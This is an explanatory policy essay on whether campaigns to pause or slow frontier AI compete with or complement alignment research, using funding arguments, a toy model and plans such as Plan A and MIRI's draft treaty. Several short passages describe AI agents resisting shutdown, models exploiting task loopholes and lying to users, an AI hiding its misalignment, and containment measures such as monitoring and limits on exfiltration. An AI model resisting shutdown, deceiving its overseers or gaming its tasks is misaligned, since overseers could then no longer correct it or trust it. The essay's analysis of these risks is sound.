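# Do campaigns to slow AI and foundational alignment research compete or complement each other?

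## The two activities and what competing or complementing would mean

Slowdown advocacy and alignment research are two responses to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Slowdown advocacy is public campaigning, lobbying or organising to make companies and governments halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Most people in both groups worry that companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to keep control of them.

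Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether the two activities help each other. A campaigner can argue that research will come too late unless somebody slows the AI companies down. A researcher can reply that delay is no use unless researchers use the time to do the research, and that the campaign is spending money that would fund that work.

### Pausing, slowing down, and who campaigns for it

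A pause is a temporary or indefinite halt to training AI systems more capable than today's strongest. Training is the stage when a company produces a model using data and large numbers of specialised chips, so a pause would leave existing models in use. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of frontier AI development without halting it. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

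People who want a slowdown often reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged labs to improve their models more slowly but said he did not mean a halt to training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A slowdown can also take several forms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), lists proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include a temporary pause, a requirement that labs reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research (70 and 25 percent in the group's example), a rule that labs do their AI research with models nine months old, and a monthly cap on the risk of catastrophe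 each company may run.

Anyone who asks for a pause also has to set resume conditions, meaning what somebody must show before the pause ends. PauseAI's proposal (2024) would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only once developers can guarantee safety and only under democratic control. PauseAI also accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would never end. Whether the campaign's conditions can be met therefore depends on what alignment researchers find out.

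The main campaigning bodies are these:

- PauseAI has organised volunteers since 2023 and is now present in more than 15 countries, according to two of its members, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists protests, lobbying and public information among its methods.
- PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Its founder wrote in a Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, that it lobbies and builds local groups around a treaty to pause frontier development.
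- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and now collects signatures against "unsafe superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.
- ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and reports that it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.
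- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, spent most of its history on alignment research and now concentrates on persuading policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI. For MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to that end, while conceding that the political will for it does not yet exist.

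A ban on superintelligence is narrower than a pause because it forbids only one end product. A lab that obeyed the ban would still have to stop before reaching that product, so campaigning for a ban also counts as slowdown advocacy.

Amodei says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that in September Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering it. Barrett (2026) described a bill in the US Congress for a permanent ban in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. After the November midterm elections, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI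 itself.

### Foundational research and work on current models

Foundational alignment research deals with basic theory and general methods, and its researchers expect it to produce benefits over years rather than in the next model release. MIRI's work on corrigibility is an example. Suppose designers give an AI agent a shutdown button. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it achieves nothing once it is off. If the designers reward the agent for shutting down, it may instead have a reason to press the button itself or provoke someone into pressing it. MIRI's researchers looked for a utility function, a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise, that would give the agent no reason to do any of these things and would carry over to any new systems it builds. They could do this without studying any particular model.

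Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is at the other end. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose credits this method with turning ungovernable language models into helpful assistants. Researchers can see within one round of training whether it worked.

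Plenty of research falls between these two, such as general methods that researchers test on whatever models exist. A pause would affect the two kinds differently. Theorists mostly need time, and lose little if no stronger model appears. Researchers who study how real models misbehave need models capable of that misbehaviour, and wouldn't have them if a pause came too early. Gan uses a looser term, safety research, to cover alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Figures for "safety" spending or staff therefore usually cover much more than foundational alignment research.

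### Complements that share a budget

Two activities are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes when it lowers that value. A piano and piano lessons are complements because lessons do more for a child who can practise at home, and a piano is worth more in a house where somebody is learning to play. Lessons from a teacher and a good video course are at least partly substitutes because a child who has one gains less from the other.

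If the family now gets 3,000 dollars for music and the parents spend all of it on a piano, they have nothing left for lessons. The piano has crowded out the lessons, meaning that buying it used money that would otherwise have gone to them. (Crowding out can also involve people or attention.) This can happen even though the family still thinks pianos and lessons belong together. Whether it happens depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the purchase. If the parents would otherwise have spent the money on a holiday, or if a grandmother gave it on condition that it buy a piano, the piano did not crowd out the lessons.

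The same holds for campaigns and research. A donor with 10 million dollars might be certain that slowdown advocacy and foundational research each achieve little without the other. Each dollar given to a campaign would still be unavailable for research. If the two are complements, the donor has a reason to fund both, but a bad split also does more harm, because giving too much to the campaign leaves research short of money and lowers the value of any time the campaign gains. Gan describes a similar bind inside a frontier lab, where safety research, capability research and paying customers all compete for the same chips.

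Campaigning can also take nothing from research. A retired teacher who spends Saturday writing to a senator would not have spent it proving theorems, so the letter takes nothing from research, whatever its effect. Even if extra time and research need each other, campaigns may still draw money away from research. Likewise, a grant record that shows a donor moving money from one to the other does not prove that their results work against each other. Most disputes on this subject confuse whether the two activities compete for resources with whether their results help or hinder each other.

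### The two claims

One claim is that a pause is useless without research ready to use it. A pause by itself only delays the building of dangerous systems, so if researchers learn nothing during it, labs will resume with the same methods and run the same risk. Gan says extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection. Amodei thinks that in 2023 supporters of a pause could not answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down because he thinks current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two, if labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

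The word "ready" matters because a short pause could be over before a small field had trained new people, so the researchers would have to be in place beforehand. Belrose goes further and expects research to stall during a pause, because researchers could try their ideas only on old models. The claim about readiness applies only to pauses that end. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist would value a lasting ban even if no alignment research took place during it.

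The opposite claim is that alignment research is hopeless without more time. On this view, good alignment work is possible but slow, and labs will reach dangerous capability well before it is finished, so money spent on it now mostly pays for an incomplete answer. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the institute had grown more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding unless policy gave the field more time. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research.

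*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work) would yield less safety research per year than restraint. Researchers increasingly use AI systems to do safety research, and if development runs twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of systems before it is replaced. Competition also leads labs to put most of their human and AI labour into making AI more capable.

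The claim that slowing AI is worthless without alignment research is compatible with the claim that alignment research is hopeless without more time. Two activities are complements if more of one raises the value of the other. These claims are stronger, because they imply that each activity has almost no value without the other. If both are right, it makes sense to fund whichever activity is scarcer, but we can't tell which that is from either claim. In practice, people use the first claim to argue for funding researchers first and the second to argue for funding campaigners first.

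### How one activity can reach the other

Both claims are about time as a link between campaigns and research. A formal model can show what follows from given assumptions about time, and arguments and scenarios can test whether those assumptions are plausible. Past moratoria in other sciences provide evidence closer to observation, though from fields unlike AI. Campaigns and research can also help or harm each other through five channels besides time.

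The two activities could compete most directly for money. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has spent under 600,000 dollars in about three years, and they ask the AI safety community, which also supports research, for more. Even if everything PauseAI has spent would otherwise have gone to alignment research, the loss would be small. A campaign could also bring in donors who had never heard of alignment. Grant records show who funded what, but not where the money would otherwise have gone.

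It is just as hard to know what people would otherwise have worked on. Campaigning seems to have drawn MIRI away from research, but MIRI's leaders had written in 2020 that their main research push had largely failed, so policy displaced work they had already lost faith in. One reader of Bourgon's post predicted that the change would mainly "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". Staffing records and surveys of people in the field are evidence of how common such moves are and what prompts them.

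Campaigns may also affect research through public standing. PauseAI US's *Donate to help Pause AI* says the group will probably do most of its good by making moderate safety measures more possible, even if it never gets its treaty. The group is hoping for a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups increase support for its moderate ones. The effect can be negative if the public comes to see everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. Even if support for moderate policy grows, research need not benefit, since the same appeal dismisses talk of alignment as "tortured and confusing". The evidence on this channel comes from experiments on other social movements and the record of AI campaigns since 2023.

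Research can also affect campaigns, since both campaigners and their opponents use its findings. Campaigners can cite an experiment in which a model deceives its testers as a reason to stop AI development, while their opponents can cite a method that fixes the deception as a reason to continue. One MIRI staff member disagreed with the institute's new direction partly for this reason, arguing that government advisers and lab leaders needed strong technical arguments more than the public needed persuading. We can check how politicians, companies and campaigners have used particular findings in debate.

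The last channel is access to the labs. Outside researchers who study a lab's models depend on the lab for access, and it may be slower to admit someone who campaigns to halt its business. But pressure to slow down may also lead labs to grant more access. Amodei made employee-like access for independent evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI, and committed Anthropic to it. The relevant evidence is the terms on which labs admit outsiders and any cases in which a lab has withdrawn access.

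## A simple model of time and research effort

A short formula can show when extra time raises the value of research and when it lowers it. The formula is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured its quantities, and the figures below are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that aligning advanced AI is a single problem, and that r research teams work on it for T years before somebody builds a dangerous system. Together they do rT team-years of work. Suppose also that each team-year has the same small chance, 1/W, of producing the solution, however much work came before it. W is then the average amount of work the problem takes, so it measures the size of the problem. The chance that every team-year fails is (1 − 1/W) multiplied by itself rT times, which is very close to exp(−rT/W) when W is large. (Exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.)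 The chance of solving the problem in time is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−rT/W)

With ten teams, five years and a problem of size 500, the teams do a tenth of the average work required and P is 9.5 percent. If the problem has size 50, they do the average amount required and P is 63 percent.

### When time and research are complements

One more team raises P by about (T/W) exp(−rT/W), which is the derivative of P with respect to r. T appears twice in that expression because a longer deadline has two effects on the new team's value. The team gets more years to work, but the other teams also become more likely to solve the problem without it. Differentiating again, this time with respect to T, shows which effect is larger:

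∂²P/∂r∂T = (1/W) exp(−rT/W) (1 − rT/W)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends on whether rT is smaller than W. If it is, more time raises the value of research and the two are complements. Once rT exceeds W, they are substitutes.

| rT/W at the start | P at the start | P after doubling research or time | P after doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 33.0% |
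| 1 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 98.2% |

In the first row, doubling either research or time adds 8.6 percentage points. Doubling both adds 23.5 points, more than the 17.2 from doubling each alone and summing the gains. In the second row, doubling either one adds 23.3 points and doubling both adds 35.0, less than the sum of 46.5. For steps as large as a doubling, the joint gain falls below the sum of the separate gains before rT reaches W, when rT/W is about 0.48 and P is 38 percent.

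People who think alignment is far from solved should see campaigns and research as complements, while those who think the existing teams will probably finish in time should see them as substitutes. In the second case, either more time or more teams would remove most of the remaining risk.

The formula also implies that an extra year is worth most when rT equals W, and little when research is either very slow or very fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a similar pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks instead how long people alive today should wait for a safer superintelligence, given that many will die of age and illness in the meantime. A short wait is enough if safety research moves very fast, and waiting gains too little to justify the deaths if it moves very slowly. The longest delays make sense when research is fairly slow but still fast enough to make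 waiting worthwhile. Bostrom found one exception, where it is best never to launch because the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose a donor has 20 million dollars. Ten teams have five years to work, so rT starts at 50. Each million can fund either one more team or advocacy that adds b years.

| | All research | Even split | All advocacy |
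|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 (six months per million) | 30 × 5 = 150 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 10 × 15 = 150 |
| b = 0.1 (five weeks per million) | 30 × 5 = 150 | 20 × 6 = 120 | 10 × 7 = 70 |

P always rises with rT, so the donor should choose the split with the largest rT, whatever the value of W. Two donors could therefore disagree a hundredfold about how hard alignment is and still agree on how to divide the money. Even when time and research are complements, the largest rT may come from funding only one of them. If W is 500 and b is 0.1, for example, they are complements throughout the second row, yet the donor should spend everything on research.

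The next million dollars adds T team-years if it funds another team, or br team-years if it funds advocacy, which gives each of the r teams b more years. Advocacy adds more when br is larger than T. Each new team strengthens the case for advocacy because more people can use the extra time. At b = 0.1, advocacy becomes worth funding only once there are 50 teams, after 40 million dollars of research spending. With a budget of 20 million, the donor should give something to advocacy if a million dollars of it adds more than two months.

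Campaigners and researchers therefore disagree partly about how much it costs to delay dangerous AI by a year. If one person thinks 20 million dollars of campaigning would delay it by ten years and another thinks two years, they could agree about everything else in the model and still want to spend the money differently.

The cost of gaining time depends on whom a campaign has to persuade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they use for research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A campaign that persuades a single lab therefore gains much less time than one that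 secures a rule for all three, though it may also cost less.

In the same model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule cuts it to 4.1 percent. Much of the apparent advantage of buying time comes from Gan's assumptions that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times the learning. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the starting figure of 75 percent "for the sake of example".

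Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a richer version of the donor's problem in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Their philanthropist buys both safety research and influence over AI development, with diminishing returns to each. This favours a split, since the first dollars spent on either do the most good. Cook and Corlouer mainly wanted to know how fast to spend. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a growth model and concludes that society invests far too little in safety and alignment research. Both results support a larger budget, but neither gives a value for b.

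### When a pause slows research too

The budget example assumes that researchers work as fast in the extra years as in ordinary ones, but they may work more slowly if, for instance, they need new models to study. Let d be research speed during a pause as a fraction of normal speed. If a campaign wins E extra years, the total work done is r(T + dE).

Only the product of b and d now matters to the donor. If a million dollars buys six months but research runs at a fifth of its usual speed, an even split gives 20 × (5 + 0.2 × 5) = 120, the same as if a million bought about five weeks of research at normal speed. A donor can therefore reject advocacy either because campaigns are expensive or because research would stall. Better campaigning addresses the first problem by lowering the price of each extra year, while planning research that can continue through a pause addresses the second by raising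 d.

The claim that a pause is useless without research ready to use it is the case where d is near zero. The total stays at rT whether the pause lasts one year or thirty. (With hardly any researchers, r is near zero and the result is much the same.)

The claim that research is hopeless without more time means that rT/W is near zero unless somebody extends T. For a problem of size 5,000, ten teams with five years have a 1 percent chance of finding a solution, and 20 million dollars of research raises that to 3 percent. If a treaty added 50 years at full research speed, the ten teams would have a 10 percent chance, and the same 20 million dollars would raise it to 28 percent. The money would therefore increase the chance of a solution by about nine times as much with the treaty as without it.

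But the formula doesn't favour time over research here. Eleven times as many teams would help just as much as eleven times as many years. Time has to come first only if we also assume that nobody could hire that many good researchers, or that the work has to happen in sequence. *A note about differential technological development* gives an example of sequential work. Out of 1,000 person-years of research, people can do 900 side by side, but the other 100 consist of four strands that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish those strands, even if the trade gets all 900 of the other person-years done. The product rT cannot represent this case, because it implies that a large enough increase in r would make up for the lost years.

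Gan's paper on risk ceilings contains a close parallel to d. During a pause, safety knowledge grows at 2.16 times its usual speed if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety, and at half its usual speed if all computing power goes to customers. Gan set the productivity of research so that a year's pause at the usual speed would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, figures also taken from the AI Futures Project's example. At 2.16 times the usual speed, a year's pause at the start of the period cuts the chance to 15 percent. At half speed, Gan's formula gives about 57 percent. A campaign that wins a pause without any say over the freed computing power could lose most of the possible benefit.

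Gan also counts a danger that the simple model ignores: existing systems may cause a catastrophe while everyone waits. A short pause lowers the total risk only if

m × A > w

where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger from keeping today's system in use for that month. At the start of Gan's scenario the left side is about 0.119 and the right side 0.002, so waiting pays easily. By month 15.9 of 18 it no longer pays at normal research speed, because the current system has become dangerous and little danger is left for new knowledge to reduce. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and any pause adds risk. On this account the first claim is too mild, since an empty pause would do harm.

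### When each activity changes the other's number

So far, research money has changed only r and campaign money only T. Two more terms allow each kind of spending to affect both. Each million spent on research shortens the time available by c years, and each million spent on campaigns adds g teams. Either c or g can be negative.

Research shortens T if its results also help labs build stronger models, and even a small spillover of this kind can reverse the donor's choice. In the earlier case where b is 0.1, spending everything on research was best. If c is also 0.1, the thirty teams have only three years, and the total falls from 150 to 90, while an even split gives 100.

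Nobody has measured this spillover, so modellers have guessed its size. In the AI Futures Project's example, the minimum shares would leave labs 5 percent of their computing power for capabilities. The group assumed that the required safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly, doubling the capability research under the rule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found that a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed division of computing power before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

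Safety research can also bring the danger forward without making any model more capable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a "risk compensation effect". Suppose a government facing a war would launch a superintelligent system at any risk below 20 percent, although humanity as a whole should accept no more than 1 percent. If a published technique lowers the risk from 30 to 15 percent, the government will launch a system it would otherwise have held back. Research can also delay the danger if its findings alarm governments enough to slow development, in which case c is negative.

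Advocacy can raise or lower r. Bostrom suggests that even a failed call for a pause might increase funding for safety work, as a more acceptable alternative. If each million spent on advocacy brought in enough of this funding for half a team, an even split at b = 0.1 would rise from 120 to 150, the same as spending everything on research. But Bostrom also warns that AI companies might respond to the campaign by uniting against it, playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers. Suppose each million spent on advocacy instead removed half a team, and b were 0.5. An even split would fall from 200 to 150, and spending everything on advocacy would leave fifteen years with nobody working. A smaller campaign would still be worthwhile, since spending 5 million on advocacy and 15 million on research gives about 169.

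### What the formula leaves out

A campaign can also shorten the time available, which would make b negative. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. For example, a campaign might draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race between them, or an early pause might seem pointless afterwards and lead people to refuse a later one that would have been useful. Even if a campaign gains time, the extra time may not reduce danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can reduce total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Their result concerns technology in general, so it shows that delay could increase risk but not how large this effect is for AI.

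The formula also treats every year alike. The AI Futures Project thinks time is worth most late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's basic scenario, time is worth more early on because what researchers learn then protects every later system. Gan then tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of all early knowledge goes out of date. The best moment for a year's pause moved from the start to month 9, but pausing then rather than at the start lowered the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. In that scenario, having the pause matters far more than its exact timing.

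Multiplying r by T is a modeling choice. *Against racing to AGI* uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other AI research pushes the capability frontier forward. The paper stresses that holding back the frontier matters a great deal in this model. But if safety depends only on the gap between the frontier and the safe range, a unit of safety progress has the same effect as a unit of restraint. Research and slowdowns would then be substitutes even when the problem is far from solved, so the rule about rT and W holds only if research works roughly as the formula assumes.

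Finally, alignment may have no solution. If s is the chance that one exists, P becomes s × (1 − exp(−rT/W)). A lower s reduces the value of research and of time in the same proportion, so the best split of the budget stays the same. In this formula, delay has value only because it gives researchers more time to finish the work.

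## The argument that a pause is worthless without research to fill it

In the simple model, extra years are worth only as much as the research that people do in them. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would leave researchers with little useful to do. Since then, two groups have written detailed plans for slowing or halting AI. The plans differ on how much research should continue and on which models.

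### Belrose's case and the replies

Belrose wrote *AI pause will likely backfire* for an online debate in September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for a pause. She thought people learn to align AI systems mostly by trial and error, in which they train a model, watch how it misbehaves and change the training. She argued that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, so they couldn't tell whether their ideas worked on stronger ones.

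Belrose drew her evidence from the history of the field. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI, the leading institute of that period, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Stuart Russell proposed "assistance games", in which an AI treats human preferences as unknown and learns them by watching people, but many researchers came to see the idea as mostly irrelevant to modern systems. In Belrose's account, the real progress came later, with RLHF and other methods developed on large language models. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

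Critics replied that researchers could keep working with existing models during a pause. This is a good answer to the historical argument, which relies on the years before 2020, when researchers had no capable models to study. A pause would not take away the models they have now.

Another reply was that RLHF may not be progress at all. It may teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its underlying goals, and the older theorists had always expected a dangerous AI to be good at working out what people want. On this view, the failure of theory-first research is not evidence that the approach that replaced it will work, since both could fail.

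David Manheim, who had written another essay for the debate, complained that Belrose was attacking a straw man. He wanted a halt only until governments built a lasting international system that would permit powerful models developers had shown to be safe. Belrose answered that governments would probably never agree to such a system. She put the chance of tyranny if they did at 30 to 40 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. If those odds are right, a global pause is a bad idea even if research flourishes during it. She listed a possible net gain for alignment research among the pause's effects, behind tyranny and the danger of very sudden progress afterwards.

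AI has changed since 2023 in ways that weaken her argument about research. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, point to recent models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. If a pause began today, researchers could study these failures directly. Amodei came to support a slowdown for much the same reason.

Trial and error also has a limit, because researchers get no useful feedback from a stronger model about a failure they can't see. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that a clever AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to.

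### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. They call the strategy Plan A and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the agreement delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and track down existing chips. The authors think the governments could find 98.5 percent of them. The governments move these chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s companies train stronger models again, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling,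 when it is at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of AIs at that level then work on alignment.

This meets Belrose's objection by giving researchers gradually stronger models to study. The two countries slow down only as much as safety requires. Companies also have to publish how they train their models, which Kokotajlo expects to make safety research go much better. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, adds that the companies would solve alignment step by step, with regulators banning only the most obviously dangerous practices.

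The plan relies on AIs to work out how to make AIs trustworthy, before anyone can trust the AIs doing the work. It therefore depends on control, which means arranging things so that an AI can do no serious harm even if it tries. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from rival companies would watch everything and pass anything suspicious to human monitors, and researchers would deliberately build a few misaligned AIs under tight security to see what they tried. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one until the alignment work is done.

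Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could plausibly do it in a few years, provided they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. He still expects the world to fail, because he doubts that governments will do anything like this well. The authors give Plan A, or something close to it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

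### Plan S

*AI 2040*'s authors use the name Plan S for a complete and lasting halt. Alexander gives their reasons for rejecting it:

- Treaties collapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If a halt ends with alignment no further along, the race simply starts again.
- Some chips will escape the inspectors. A government that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might need rather more than ten years to reach a decisive lead with them, but a halt of fifty years would give it the time.
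- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, nobody can verify a ban.

He adds a fourth reason of his own, which is that the longer the world waits, the greater the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

These are reasons to finish alignment research within a decade or two, and they leave open how capable AI should be during that research. The authors accept this, and say Plan S is preferable if the deal looks stable and stronger AIs would do little for safety research early on. But they expect even a well-run Plan S to collapse within about a decade.

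Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and they would restrict research that improves algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Their draft lets anyone run up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, without monitoring. In a week, those chips can do a hundredth of the computation the draft allows for a single training run. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years a week on the same chips could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today. Alexander thinks that stopping such progress entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian. Under Plan A, by contrast, companies publish their algorithms.

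The MIRI group also rejects the plan to have AIs do the alignment research. Early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan works only if the AIs are already aligned or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. They would rather stop AI development before any AI can automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to police how people use existing models as well as what new ones they train.

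Other supporters of Plan S have different objections. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* finds it abhorrent to hand power to AIs in little more than a decade, and thinks political momentum favours a full halt. Another reader suggested dismantling the chip factories, so that the race could not restart for years if the treaty broke down. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as their own plan or better, though a secret project with 100,000 surviving chips would then have a much larger advantage over everyone else.

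Both camps want a long pause before superintelligence. They disagree mainly about whether to pause at today's AI capabilities or wait until AIs match the best human experts. The better choice depends on how long a treaty can last and how much the more capable AIs would help.

### Whether the work carries over

The value of a pause also depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model still holds for the next. Suppose ten teams work at full speed through a ten-year pause. They do 100 team-years of work, but if only a fifth of what they learn applies to later models, the pause contributes the equivalent of 20. In the simple model, this has the same effect as research running at a fifth of its normal speed.

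The two extremes appeared in an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. One contributor would have preferred a one-year pause under an excellent research manager to a three-year pause under an average lab boss, because good management might speed up safety research more than tenfold. Another expected everyone to die as soon as any fixed-length pause ended, so they thought management hardly mattered. They valued a three-year pause three times as much as a one-year pause because people would live two years longer. The two contributors made opposite assumptions about whether research during the pause could make later systems safe.

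Alexander is cautiously hopeful about a modest advance to AIs at the level of top human experts, which may be similar enough to today's for today's methods to work about as well on them. But he also lists reasons why alignment may get worse as AIs improve. They will act more independently, scheme more coherently, have options that never came up in training, and generalise from that training in stranger ways.

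Kokotajlo expects the path to superintelligence to include several changes of basic method and many training runs, with developers stopping more than once to start over. Scher and colleagues think the hardest problems will appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Nobody can measure how much current research will carry over to systems that don't exist. Researchers can check whether methods that worked on older models still work on current ones, but the jump to those later systems may be of a different kind.

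If most of what researchers learn from today's models applies to much stronger ones, a single long pause at today's level could do a great deal of good. If it applies only to slightly stronger models, a limit on capabilities that rises in small steps is better, because researchers can correct their methods at each step. If almost none of it applies to stronger models, researchers need time at every level, and a pause now would mostly give them practice.

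Foundational research is partly an attempt to avoid this problem. A proof about how any agent with certain properties would treat its shutdown button applies to future agents as well as present ones, provided they have those properties. Belrose objected that real systems turned out not to have the properties the older theory assumed.

### What would end a pause

In 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions that governments might require: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.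 They describe the details as open to debate.

None of this is in the articles of their draft treaty. The treaty has unlimited duration. The United States and China, as the first members of its Executive Council, can amend it if both agree, and must hold a review conference every three years. Defenders of this approach reasonably say that people who know more should make the decision later, but an impatient government could declare a vague condition met.

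Plan A has no fixed end date either, and it would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Its earlier stages are easier to judge, because people can attack a data centre's security and see whether an AI could get out. The last stage is much harder to judge, because people have to be very certain that the AIs are aligned before giving them authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, and Alexander describes no test for whether they are. In his best case, researchers replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction.

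The research plan that accompanies *AI 2040* has more exact definitions. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, people should hand over the management of AI development to AIs once they can do all the remaining safety work and would make each new generation more aligned, wiser and more competent than the last. The plan is written for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months, not for two governments with a treaty, and its authors call it a very rough draft. Anyone using the definition would still have to find out whether a given AI met it.

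Before a pause can safely end, researchers have to produce a method that works on systems stronger than any they have tested, and a way to detect failures that an AI is trying to hide. MIRI's suggested track record would be only partial evidence that they had succeeded. Researchers would build it during the halt on existing models and small new ones, but the drafters expect the hardest problems to appear later.

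### What the two plans allow

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New models | None above 10^24 training operations; inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 | Companies train them under a rising ceiling, then pause at top-expert level |
| Existing models | People keep using them, but may not train them much further | People keep using them until stronger ones replace them |
| Research on algorithms | Officials ban or monitor work that advances general capability | Companies continue it and publish the results |
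| Alignment research | No exemption by name; officials may exempt safety evaluations and other work they consider safe | AIs do most of it, on a vast scale |

Under MIRI's draft, an alignment team could freely run experiments that use up to about a week of training on 16 H100 chips. Larger experiments would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an official list. A team could not test a new way of training models to be honest at that scale until officials added it to the list. They might hesitate, because methods such as RLHF make a model more useful as well as better behaved, and the draft restricts research that significantly raises general capability.

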